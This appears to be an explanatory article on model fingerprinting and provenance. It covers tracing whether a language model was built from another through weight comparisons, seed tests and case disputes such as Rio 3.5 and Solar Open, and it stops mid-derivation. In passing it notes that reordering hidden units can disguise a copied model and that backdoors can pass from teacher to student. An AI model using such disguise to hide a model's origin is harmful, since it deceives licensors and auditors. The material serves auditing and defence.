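# Model fingerprinting and provenance: how to tell whether one AI model was built from another

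## What it means for one model to be derived from another

Model provenance is the history of how a trained AI model got its parameters, the numbers set during training, and especially whether its developers started from someone else's model. Training a large language model from scratch takes vast amounts of computing power and text. Adapting a published model takes far less, and the person who uploads the result can misdescribe its origins. Model fingerprinting methods examine the models themselves to check a developer's disputed claim to have trained a model from scratch.

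In June 2026, a member of the Nex-AGI team, posting on GitHub as 00INDEX, charged that the supposedly original Rio-3.5-Open-397B was a blend of Nex's own model and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. Rio was released by IplanRIO, the technology company of Rio de Janeiro's city government. In the revised model card, prefeitura-rio's *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*, the developers acknowledge that they started from the blend and say they had uploaded the wrong version. In AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026), an outside developer reviewed the published evidence and found it strong but not legal proof of plagiarism. He did not rerun the comparison of the models' numbers.

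Licensors have the most obvious interest in such cases, since many open-weight models (models that anyone can download) carry licence terms that bind whoever builds on them. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) adds independent auditors, who want to track models that nobody can easily monitor once they are public. Buyers worry about inherited faults. Cisco, the networking company, which publishes a toolkit for checking lineage, points out that a firm that doesn't know its model's parent cannot tell whether a flaw in that parent affects its own products, and that investigators of a security incident have the same problem. Regulators also have an interest, because the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document their training data and methods. There are many candidates to check, since Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models,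 hosts over three million public ones, according to its autumn 2026 report as summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*.

### Weights, initialization and training

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights, which are stored in the model's files as matrices and vectors. Before training, a program sets the weights to random values, called the initialization. A number called the seed determines these values, so the same program with the same seed produces the same initialization. During training, the program feeds the network text, measures how badly the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this step many times.

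Zhu and colleagues write training as $\theta = A(\theta^0)$, where $\theta^0$ is the set of starting weights, $\theta$ is the finished set, and $A$ is everything else, including the training data, their order, the settings, and the random choices made during training. Fine-tuning has the same form, except that $\theta^0$ is another model's finished weights instead of a random draw. Most fingerprinting depends on that difference. Another developer can copy an architecture or collect the same data, but a new random draw of billions of numbers will not resemble an earlier one by chance.

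### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. Cisco notes that Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral build theirs from the same components, so a matching design is weak evidence of copying. Better evidence comes from comparing the models' weights, the numerical values inside those components.

The model looks up each token of the text in an embedding table, which has one row of $d$ numbers for each token in the vocabulary. That row becomes a vector $x$, which passes through a stack of blocks, 32 of them in the Llama 7B models that Zhu and colleagues examined. Each block starts with attention, a step that moves information between tokens. The query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$ determine how much one token draws on another. For tokens $i$ and $j$, the model takes the dot product of $W_Q x_i$ and $W_K x_j$, adjusted for their positions in the text,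 and a high score means that token $i$ draws heavily on token $j$.

The block then sends each token's vector through a feed-forward layer. In most current models this layer computes

$$f(x) = D\,(\sigma(Gx) \odot Ux),$$

where $G$ and $U$ are matrices with $h$ rows and $d$ columns, $D$ has $d$ rows and $h$ columns, $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The layer has $h$ hidden units. Unit number 5, for example, consists of row 5 of $G$, row 5 of $U$ and column 5 of $D$. Anyone can swap unit 5 with unit 80 in all three matrices and the output stays exactly the same, a property called permutation symmetry. It gives a copyist a free way to scramble a stolen model, and it also gives the statistician a handle for computing error rates.

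Small normalization layers sit between these steps. The usual kind, RMSNorm, divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each entry by a learned scale. Each layer has only $d$ of these scales, a tiny part of the model, and they change little under fine-tuning, so it is tempting to compare them between models.

### Ways of building on an existing model

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller and more specific set of data, such as questions with good answers. This may change every weight, but usually only slightly. A variant that uses fewer computing resources, the low-rank adapter or LoRA, freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains only a correction, giving $W' = W + BA$. Here $B$ has few columns and $A$ has equally few rows, so the correction can change $W$ in only a few independent directions. The developer may ship the adapter as a separate file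 or add it into $W$, which produces what looks like an ordinary set of weights.

Continued pretraining returns to plain next-token prediction on a large body of text. Zhu and colleagues include Llemma, a model descended from Llama 2 and trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers continued pretraining on up to 5.5 trillion tokens. With more of this training, the weights can drift further. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the updates make highly rated answers more likely. This changes the values of the weights but not their layout.

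Some operations change the weights with no training at all. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small number of levels, so that the model takes less memory, and this disturbs nearly every value by a little. Pruning cuts away layers, hidden units or individual weights. Meta pruned Llama 3.1 8B to get the starting point for Llama 3.2 3B, and Zhu and colleagues could work out which layer of the larger model each layer of the smaller one came from. Merging combines several models with the same layout, often by averaging. If the charge against Rio was right, each of its weights was roughly

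$$w_{\text{Rio}} \approx 0.6\,w_{\text{Nex}} + 0.4\,w_{\text{Qwen}},$$

so the model had two parents, and neither contributed an intact copy.

Upcycling turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts, a design in which a small router sends each token to a few of many parallel feed-forward layers. The developer makes those parallel layers by copying one trained layer several times, and further training makes the copies differ. Developers also copy parts of one model into another. Zhu and colleagues infer that StripedHyena-Nous-7B, whose architecture differs from that of Mistral 7B, reuses Mistral's embedding table and some of its attention matrices. A single verdict on the whole model would not show that only some parts were reused.

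In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. If the student starts from random weights, it contains none of the teacher's weights, however closely it imitates the teacher.

### Two definitions of descent

Zhu and colleagues call two models independent if their random initializations were drawn independently. The null hypothesis of their test is $H_0: \theta_1 \perp \theta_2$, meaning that the two sets of weights are statistically independent. They treat everything in $A$ as fixed, so training two models on the same data does not make them dependent, and neither does distilling one from the other's outputs. As a check, they trained two OLMo models with the same architecture on the same dataset, changing only the initialization and the order of the data, and counted the pair as independent.

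Cisco's Model Provenance Constitution (2026) counts two models as related if and only if a "causal chain of weight derivation" connects them. The chain has one or more steps, each of which may be further training of a trained model, distillation, a mechanical change such as quantization, pruning or merging, or plain copying. The document also lists eight kinds of resemblance that do not establish a link. Among them are an independent reproduction (OpenLLaMA has the architecture and tokenizer of Llama 2, but its makers trained it from scratch), two sizes from one family such as Llama 2 7B and 13B, a shared vocabulary, and separate training runs that happened to use the same seed.

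| Pair of models | Zhu and colleagues | Cisco |
|---|---|---|
| A model and its fine-tuned copy | not independent | linked |
| A teacher and a student that began from its own random start | independent | linked |
| Two separate runs from one seed | not independent | not linked |
| Two runs from different seeds on the same data | independent | not linked |

Two training runs that share a random seed start from the same initial weights, so their final weights are statistically dependent, and a good enough test should be able to detect this. But neither developer used anything the other had trained. An auditor who finds dependence between two models built with one laboratory's code should rule out a shared seed before suggesting that one was copied from the other.

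Distillation matters far more in practice. In July, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence for American claims that the Chinese company Moonshot had used distillation for its Kimi K3 model. Even if the claims were true, Kimi K3 would be independent of its teacher under Zhu and colleagues' definition, provided Moonshot had started from its own random weights. A comparison of weights that found no link would then be correct, but it would not show whether Moonshot had used distillation.

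Cisco's definition is hard to apply when one model is trained on another's text. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Cisco and the company VAIL, narrows the definition so that formal distillation creates a link but training on synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote, does not by itself. The study includes NVIDIA's AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which NVIDIA trained onward from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. DeepSeek had made that model by fine-tuning a Qwen model on text from its own R1. The Qwen model is clearly an ancestor of AceReason under both Cisco's definition and that of Zhu and colleagues. Under Cisco's, R1 is also an ancestor if fine-tuning on its text counts as distillation, as the model's name suggests, but not if it counts as synthetic-data training, as the procedure suggests. Under Zhu and colleagues' definition, R1 is not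 an ancestor.

A wider definition that includes distillation is useful for tracing a security flaw, because the investigator needs to consider every route by which the flaw could have spread. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work in which specially built backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off) passed from teacher to student. But a relation that leaves no shared weights needs different evidence. It seems clearer to call a model a descendant only if its training or construction started from another model's weights, and to treat distillation as a separate relation.

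Cisco also requires one of three kinds of evidence to label a pair of models as linked: official documentation that names the parent and the method, verification of the model files, or an authoritative third-party analysis. Names and architectural similarity are not enough, and doubtful cases are labelled independent. Cisco's reason is that a false accusation does immediate harm, while other checks can still catch a missed link. That is sensible in a licence dispute, but for a company asking whether its chatbot inherited a backdoor, a missed link may well do more harm than a false accusation.

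### Hashes, fingerprints and watermarks

The simplest identifier is a file hash. A function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing a single byte of the file produces a completely different string. Two model files with the same hash can be treated as identical. Different hashes are almost no evidence that the models are independent, because anyone who rounds the weights, saves them in another format or trains for one more step gets a new hash while keeping nearly all of the model.

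What went into the hash also matters. According to its documentation, Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* hashes a model's configuration, its list of layer types and sizes. When two configurations match exactly, the toolkit returns "Confirmed Match" and leaves the similarity of the weights out of the final score. This is inconsistent with Cisco's own Constitution, under which a shared architecture does not prove derivation. The toolkit would report a confirmed match for two OLMo models with identical configurations and different seeds.

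To recognise an altered copy, an auditor needs a signal that survives the alteration. A fingerprint is a feature the model already has, such as the pattern of values in its query and key matrices, so the developer doesn't need to prepare anything for an auditor to use it. A watermark is a signal the owner plants, for instance by training the model to give a preset response to a strange input, called the trigger. Zeng and colleagues argue that watermarks can lower a model's quality, may not survive heavy retraining, and can't help an owner who didn't plant one before release. Some papers also call planted signals fingerprints.

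An auditor's options depend on their access to the model. With weight access, also called white-box access, the auditor can read the model's matrices directly, as Nex could with Rio. An auditor with query access, or black-box access, can only send inputs and examine the outputs, which is usually the case when a company offers its model as an online service. Query access provides weaker evidence, and Zeng and colleagues warn that further instruction training, or even a change to the standing instructions that precede each conversation, can disrupt that evidence.

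### Measuring how often a method is wrong

Most methods give each pair of models a similarity score, and the auditor picks a threshold above which a pair counts as related. A false positive is an independent model reported as a descendant. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of related pairs that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of unrelated pairs that do.

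Cisco tested its toolkit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, and the toolkit misclassified four. The precision and recall reported in Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* imply that it missed three related pairs and classified one unrelated pair as related. That gives a true positive rate of 52/55, about 95%, and a false positive rate of 1/56, about 1.8%.

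That 1.8% error rate matters more when someone uses the method to search many models for a parent. Suppose an auditor compares one original model with each of the roughly 150 base models in Cisco's reference database. At 1.8% per comparison, the auditor would wrongly identify two or three of them as parents on average. The real rate might be lower, because Cisco deliberately chose hard cases. It might also be higher, because one error in 56 gives a 95% confidence interval from under 0.1% to nearly 10%.

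The area under the curve, or AUC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one. If three related pairs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and three unrelated pairs score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the related pair scores higher in eight of the nine possible comparisons, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5. Zeng and colleagues report an AUC of 1.0 for their method on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, along with a true positive rate of 100% at a false positive rate of 1%. One false alarm among 90 unrelated pairs would already exceed 1%, so the second result adds little to the first. Even with no false alarms on those 90 pairs, the method could still have an underlying false positive rate of about 3%.

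A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the two models were independent. When Zhu and colleagues compared feed-forward weights in Llama 2 7B and OpenLLaMA 7B, they got 0.36, meaning that more than a third of independent pairs would look at least as similar. For Llama 2 7B and its fine-tuned descendant Vicuna 7B v1.5, the value was about $10^{-308}$, near the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic can represent. A p-value is easy to misread as the probability that the accused developer is innocent. If an auditor tests a thousand independent models against the same reference model and flags everything below 0.01, the auditor will falsely accuse about ten developers.

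## Why a fine-tuned model's weights stay close to its parent's

Comparing weights is a good test of descent if fine-tuning moves a model's weights only a short distance and separate training runs finish far apart. Fine-tuning usually does keep the weights close to the parent's, though very long retraining can move them further. Separately trained models do finish far apart, but they resemble each other more than simple probability predicts, so an auditor can't calculate the false positive rate from a formula alone.

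### Training as a path

A model's weights are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Training moves that point along a path from a random start to the finished weights. Fine-tuning continues from the end of the parent's path. If three developers fine-tune Llama 2, one on medicine, one on finance and one on code, the paths of their models all branch from the same point. A model trained from scratch follows its own path from its own random start.

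A fine-tuned model's weights tend to stay close to its parent's because fine-tuning uses few steps, and small ones. In *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models*, Gueta, Venezian and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa with a learning rate of 0.00005. Under Adam, the usual training algorithm, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate. A thousand steps would move a weight by about 0.05 if they all pushed the same way, and by about 0.0016 if their directions were random. Real fine-tuning falls somewhere between the two. Typical weights are a few hundredths in size, so the smaller figure is a change of a few per cent.

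The weights from separate training runs also stay apart, at least in very small networks. *An Investigation of the Weight Space to Monitor the Training Progress* (2020) grouped checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, by their distance from one another. Each group contained the checkpoints of exactly one training run. The largest of these networks had 2,160 weights.

### Cosine similarity in high dimensions

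The usual way to compare two sets of weights $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}.$$

It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose $u$ and $v$ are independent random vectors, each with $n$ entries that average zero. If we rotate the space so that $v$ lies along the first axis, the cosine between them is the first coordinate of $u$ divided by the length of $u$. Dividing every coordinate of $u$ by that length makes their squares add up to 1, so each square averages $1/n$ and the cosine has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. A 4096 × 4096 matrix has 4096² entries, so the standard deviation is 1/4096, or about 0.00024.

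Now take a descendant that has moved away from its parent, at right angles, by 1% of the parent's length. Its cosine with the parent is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.01^2}} \approx 0.99995,$$

which is about 4,096 standard deviations above what chance would give. Even if the descendant had moved ten times the parent's length, the cosine would be about 0.1, or 400 standard deviations. If trained weights really behaved like random vectors, almost no amount of retraining could hide a model's origin.

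### Where the random-vector model fails

The weights of unrelated models are more similar than random vectors would be. In *SeedPrints*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small 12-layer language models from different seeds and computed the cosine over all their weights. Unrelated models scored between 0.30 and 0.33. Random vectors with a hundred million entries, one for each weight in a model of that size, would typically score about 0.0001.

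The normalization scales are a likely cause. Developers normally start them all at 1, so they begin the same in every run. A model with 12 blocks and vectors of 768 numbers has about 19,000 scales, which add about 19,000 to the squared length of its weight vector. Another 110 million weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, a common starting value, add about 44,000. By this rough estimate, the scales alone would give two untrained, unrelated models a cosine of about 0.3, even though they make up only about 0.02% of the weights.

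The prediction for descendants fails less often. Tong and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with five models built from it:

| Descendant of Llama 2 7B | Tokens of further training | Cosine with the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance-7B | 5 million | 0.9979 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 370 million | 0.9985 |
| WizardMath 7B | 1.8 billion | 1.0000 |
| Meditron 7B | 48 billion | 1.0000 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 500 billion | 0.6863 |

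The amount of further training text is a poor predictor of how far a model's weights move from its parent's. The finance model had the least further training but ended up farther from Llama 2 than Meditron did. CodeLlama moved much farther than the others. If its movement was at right angles to Llama 2's weight vector, it was slightly longer than that vector. Tong and colleagues count two models as related when the cosine is above 0.8, so their rule classifies CodeLlama as unrelated to Llama 2.

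A fixed threshold of 0.8 can miss a model that was built from another. After further training on a large collection of computer code, one small Llama-style model had a cosine similarity of only 0.585 with its parent. An unrelated model trained on the same code scored 0.301 against that parent, so an auditor who knew what unrelated models score could still have told the two apart. A small Qwen-style model trained on the same code stayed at 0.995, so the architecture or the training settings must also matter a good deal.

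### Equivalent models at different points

A low cosine can also come from permutation symmetry. Take a network with one input $x$ and three hidden units. Each unit multiplies $x$ by an input weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies what is left by an output weight. Let the input weights be (1, 3, −2) and the output weights (2, −1, 4), so that the network computes

$$f(x) = 2\max(0, x) - \max(0, 3x) + 4\max(0, -2x).$$

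Moving the first unit to the end changes the input weights to (3, −2, 1) and the output weights to (−1, 4, 2). The same three terms are added in a different order, so $f(x)$ is unchanged for every $x$. But the cosine between the old and new sets of six weights is −3/35, or about −0.09, so someone who looked only at the cosine would conclude that the two networks were unrelated.

A layer of $h$ units has $h!$ orderings, which is 3,628,800 for ten units, and a transformer has further symmetries. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) lists them for a whole model. Attention runs in several parallel copies called heads, and one can reorder these. One can also reorder the $d$ entries of the vectors that pass between blocks, as long as every matrix that reads or writes them follows the same order. Within a head, one can replace $W_Q$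 with $GW_Q$ and $W_K$ with $(G^{-1})^{\top}W_K$ for any invertible matrix $G$, because the attention scores depend only on the product of the two and $G$ cancels. Most current models rotate the query and key vectors to encode position, which allows fewer choices of $G$. Wolanowsky and colleagues note that their list leaves out some rescalings.

An enormous number of different weight settings can produce the same function from text to predictions. This rarely matters when nobody is trying to hide a model's origin, because training adjusts each unit in place and does not reorder them. But someone who copies a model can reorder its units on purpose, so a cosine similarity near zero between two models' weights does not show that they were built independently.

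### Regions of good models

The three-unit network also shows why averaging weights can go badly wrong. The midpoint between its two orderings has input weights (2, 0.5, −0.5) and output weights (0.5, 1.5, 3). For $x = 1$, both orderings give −1 and the midpoint gives 1.75. For $x = -1$, both orderings give 8 and the midpoint gives 1.5.

Researchers use such averages to study how models lie in relation to one another. They move in a straight line from model $A$ to model $B$ and measure the loss, meaning the prediction error, on the way. *BUMP* (2026) gives the standard definition of the loss barrier as

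$$\max_{0 \le \lambda \le 1} \mathcal{L}\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A + \lambda\theta_B\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_A) + \mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\big).$$

Two models are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is close to zero. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), researchers copied a partly trained image classifier and continued training the copies with different random choices. Copies of a small network that separated after 3% of training finished with no barrier between them. The same was true of a larger network, trained on the ImageNet photographs, when its copies separated after 20% of training. The region where a network will finish seems to be settled by that stage.

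A low barrier between two models doesn't always prove common descent. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) reports that researchers commonly find linear connections when models share an early part of their training path or have first been aligned using symmetries. *BUMP* cites a 2023 result in which reordering one network's units removed the barrier between separately trained networks. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses the richer symmetries of transformers to shrink or remove the barrier between them too. A low barrier between two models as they were published is therefore good evidence of a shared history. It is much weaker evidence if an auditor first searched for the best alignment, because that search can succeed on independent models.

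Fine-tuned models share far more than an early part of a path, and Gueta and colleagues mapped where they end up. They subtracted RoBERTa's original weights from those of each fine-tuned copy, which gives what earlier researchers had named a task vector,

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}.$$

They then grouped 280 copies by the cosine between their task vectors. The groups matched the fine-tuning datasets with 98% accuracy, although the copies for each dataset came from 20 different seeds. Ordinary distance between the weights gave no clear groups. So two developers who fine-tune the same base on the same data will tend to move its weights in the same direction, and similar task vectors are no sign that one built on the other's model.

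The fine-tuned copies also lie in a connected region of weight space. Averages of fine-tuned models did as well as the models themselves, and often better. Loss rose quickly when the researchers followed the line joining two fine-tuned models past either one. They also moved the base model in random directions by the typical length of a task vector, and the fine-tuned copies beat the resulting models in 89.8% of comparisons. *Model Stock* (2024) reports that fine-tuned models lie on a thin shell around the base, all at about the same distance after the same number of training steps.

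In an appendix, Gueta and colleagues report the experiment closest to an auditor's problem. They fine-tuned two versions of RoBERTa, the original and another team's separate re-creation, on the same datasets. The resulting models grouped by the version they came from, regardless of the fine-tuning dataset. The researchers suggest this happens because pretraining moves the weights much farther than fine-tuning does.

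All of this work used English classification tasks and models with about 120 million weights. The general pattern also holds for large language models. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls shared pretrained weights the single most important factor in whether models connect. However, CodeLlama was fine-tuned on 500 billion tokens, which is very different from any fine-tuning in the 2023 experiments.

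### Detecting the seed

If a model's training starts from random weights, the finished model might still carry some trace of them. Tong and colleagues look for that trace in how a network responds to meaningless input.

An untrained transformer can predict some tokens far more often than others. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random tokens to an untrained model with 1.2 billion weights. With seed 42, its most frequent prediction was token 23062 at all three input lengths they tried. With seed 43 it was token 20694, which the model predicted in 10.2% of trials on the longest inputs. An even spread over the vocabulary of about 50,000 would give each token 0.002%. Li and colleagues trace the effect to the feed-forward layers, whose nonlinear function treats positive and negative values differently. This pushes all vectors towards one direction, which the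 random weights determine. Attention strengthens the effect by averaging over tokens. The bias is far weaker in some designs. In a small Llama-style model, no token exceeded 0.09%, and the most frequent prediction changed with the length of the input.

Training overwrites most of these preferences, so SeedPrints tests for a faint remnant. It feeds both models the same random vectors in place of token embeddings, so neither model receives text it might have memorised. It finds the output positions with the lowest average scores in each model, keeps those that appear on both lists, and converts their scores into relative probabilities. For each position, it then uses a rank correlation called Kendall's tau to measure whether the inputs that raise the score in one model also tend to raise it in the other. Finally, it compares these correlations with a set computed from random noise and reports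 a p-value. The auditor needs access to the weights, since an ordinary chat service does not accept raw vectors.

The remnant is an average correlation of only about 0.006 between the trained models and their starting state, but it settled above chance. Tong and colleagues trained models from four seeds on about 10 billion tokens. The t-test version of the test matched each trained model to its own initialization, with p-values from $4 \times 10^{-10}$ to 0.006, while untrained models from different seeds gave p-values above 0.2. The plain cosine between a trained model and its starting weights was only about 0.58, below their 0.8 threshold, so it would have missed the match. The test also linked CodeLlama to Llama 2, with a p-value of 0.002.

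Tong and colleagues also report that training on identical data in identical order does not make models with different seeds look alike. Their experiment is indirect evidence for this, because it compares the untrained model from one seed with the trained model from another. The untrained model has learned nothing from the data, so the comparison could hardly have revealed a resemblance caused by the data. A better check is the unrelated model in their code experiment, which had learned from the same original corpus in a different order before it was trained on the code. The test correctly found no link there, with p-values above 0.4, but the experiment included very few such pairs. The results also call for caution because the test uses random noise as its baseline, and two independent language models are not random noise.

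On a benchmark of 58 ordinary published models, SeedPrints had an AUC of 0.992, and two methods that compare weights had 0.994 and 0.995. SeedPrints is useful for very early checkpoints and heavily retrained models, but it offers no advantage in routine cases. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) found independent evidence that seeds leave traces. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, they report that they could identify which of several models had written a text even when the models had learned from exactly the same data. A different random seed could be enough to make the models' writing distinguishable.

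### Do separate training runs converge?

Two lines of research seem to suggest the opposite. For *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023), Mao, Griniasty and colleagues trained image classifiers in 2,296 configurations, varying the architecture, training algorithm and seed, and saved 151,407 checkpoints. They described each checkpoint by the probabilities it assigned to every possible label for 50,000 training images. Three dimensions captured 76% of the structure in the distances between checkpoints, and fifty captured 98%. Networks that differed only in their initialization followed very similar paths.

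These paths, however, run through the space of predictions, where one point corresponds to many points in weight space. For example, the two orderings of the three-unit network make identical predictions, but their weights have a cosine of −0.09. Separate runs can therefore learn the same things in the same order and still have entirely different weights. The finding does little to weaken comparisons of weights, but it is a more serious problem for identifying a model from its answers, because good models trained on the same task will agree on most of them.

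Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, challenge weight comparison more directly. They collected models with the same architecture, subtracted the average weights, and found that a few directions in weight space accounted for most of the variation between models. They conclude that networks converge on a shared subspace, a small set of these directions, largely regardless of initialization.

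Much of Kaushik and colleagues' evidence comes from related models, which would be expected to share structure. The 500 Mistral 7B adapters are corrections to one frozen parent, and the 50 Llama 3 8B models are all fine-tuned. Nine ResNet-50 image classifiers provide a better test because each was trained from scratch on a different dataset. After Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt these classifiers from shared directions, average accuracy was 77.91%, compared with 81.00% for the originals. Some of the common structure therefore seems to arise without common descent. Their mathematical analysis doesn't show how general this is, since it covers only how well one can estimate a shared subspace if one exists.

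Models whose weights lie in a shared subspace can still differ, because each has its own coefficients, which set how far it extends along each shared direction. Suppose the columns of every 4096 by 4096 matrix were combinations of the same 16 directions. Each matrix would still have 16 × 4096 = 65,536 free coefficients. If these were random, the cosine between two independent matrices would have a standard deviation of 1/256, or about 0.004. That is sixteen times the figure for unrestricted matrices, but a close descendant with a cosine of 0.99 would still stand out clearly. If the rows were also confined to 16 shared directions, only 256 coefficients would remain and the standard deviation would rise to about 0.06. A single matrix would then be much less useful for identifying a heavily retrained model, though a large model has hundreds of matrices to combine.

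Nobody has shown two large models reaching the same weights from independent starting points, and these studies give no reason to expect it. But shared structure makes unrelated models more similar by default and reduces the number of dimensions in which they can differ. An auditor should therefore measure how unusual a suspicious score is by comparing it with scores between independently trained models of the same architecture, because a comparison with random vectors will make weak resemblances look like overwhelming evidence.

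### What the full path adds

The cosine between $A$ and $B$ equals the cosine between $B$ and $A$, so a high value shows that two models are related but not which came first. They may also be siblings with a common parent. Researchers who reconstruct family trees of models need additional evidence to work out which model descends from which.

The full training path shows the order of descent. If B is a fine-tuned copy of A, the record of A's training runs from a random start to the branching point, where B's own training begins. If both come from a third model, their paths coincide up to that model and then separate. The path also distinguishes copying from a case where two developers happened to use the same seed. A test like SeedPrints may well report a match in that case, but the two paths share only the starting point and separate as soon as training begins on different data. A copy's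 path separates from the original's only after the expensive part of the training is over.

Published models rarely come with such a record. A developer who saved checkpoints during training can offer them as proof of origin if a rival could not have fabricated a similar series.

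## A first comparison of two models' weights, and how it can mislead

Anyone who can download two models can make a first comparison in minutes. A sensible order is to compare the configuration files, then the tokenizers, then one statistic computed from the weights. The last step is to compute the same statistic for pairs of models whose relationship nobody disputes. Without it, the auditor cannot tell whether the first result is high. In January 2026 the head of a South Korean company skipped this step, accused another company of copying a Chinese model, and apologised two days later.

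### Configuration files and tokenizers

A configuration file lists a model's dimensions, such as the number of blocks and the length $d$ of the vectors that pass between them. In the Korean case, the accused model was Solar Open 100B, from the startup Upstage, and the supposed parent was GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Both use vectors of 4,096 numbers, and so does Phi-3.5-MoE, which Microsoft developed separately. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* lists 48 blocks for Solar, 46 for GLM and 32 for Phi. The shared vector length lets an auditor compare the models' vectors entry by entry, but it doesn't show that one model was copied from another. The different block counts don't rule out copying either, because a developer can delete or duplicate blocks in a copied model.

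An auditor can directly compare the vocabularies of two models' tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, said that the other model's vocabulary had about 150,000 entries and Solar's had 196,000, and that they shared about 80,000, or 41%. According to Digital Today, he contrasted this with an overlap of more than 70% between tokenizers of the same family. That comparison is valid only if both percentages use the same formula. His 41% is a share of Solar's vocabulary. The same overlap is 53% of the other model's vocabulary and about 30% of all the entries that appear in either one, which is the measure Cisco's toolkit uses.

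Vocabularies can also mislead. Cisco notes that StableLM and Pythia both use the GPT-NeoX tokenizer, although neither model took weights from the other. Conversely, a developer who continues training a copied model can give it a new vocabulary. At most, configurations and tokenizers help an auditor decide which models to compare.

### The accusation against Solar Open

Upstage had entered Solar Open in a government-funded contest to build Korean foundation models (large general-purpose models), which excluded fine-tuned versions of foreign models. On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the startup Sionic AI, publicly claimed that Solar was derived from GLM. His evidence was the cosine similarity between the two models' normalization scales. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* gives his figure as 96.8% in certain sections, while Sionic's later reanalysis gives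 it as 0.99.

The next day Kim showed training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, with some 2,000 more watching online. KoreaTechDesk reports that he also presented loss curves that began high and fell gradually, as they usually do when a model is trained from a random start. He called the similarity a statistical illusion that independent language models would naturally produce. Ko apologised on 3 January. Lee (2026), in *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model*, quotes him as conceding that the normalization values alone could not have supported a conclusion.

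In his reply, Kim correctly said that the normalization scales make up about 0.0004% of Solar, since two vectors of 4,096 scales in each of 48 blocks come to about 393,000 numbers out of 100 billion. But he also claimed this showed that the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models. Ko's comparison did not include those weights, so it could not show that they differed. KoreaTechDesk then mistakenly reported 0.0004% as the share of Solar's parameters that matched GLM's.

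After deleting his original report, Ko also argued that the two models' token embeddings had virtually the same distribution, in a post quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*. He attributed this to nearly identical architectures and training code, and complained that Upstage had not credited the code. Kim answered that major developers keep their training code private, so Upstage could not have reused it. Either way, a shared distribution is very weak evidence of shared weights. Two embedding tables could both have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02 even if no entry in one predicted the corresponding entry in the other.

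### Why the cosine was so high

Two independent weight matrices have a cosine near zero because positive and negative products cancel. Normalization scales stay mostly positive, so their products don't.

Suppose two independent models each have $n$ scales with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Because the scales are independent, the product $a_i b_i$ averages $\mu^2$. The squares $a_i^2$ and $b_i^2$ each average $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$. For large $n$, therefore,

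$$\cos(a,b) \approx \frac{n\mu^2}{n(\mu^2+\sigma^2)} = \frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}.$$

With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the formula gives 0.25/0.26, or about 0.96, so two unrelated models with such scales would score roughly Ko's 96.8%. The result depends only on the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, not on which entries are large or small. A ratio of 10% gives a cosine of 0.99, and a ratio of 23% gives 0.95.

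The remedy is mean-centring, which means subtracting each vector's own average before taking the cosine. The result is the Pearson correlation,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}.$$

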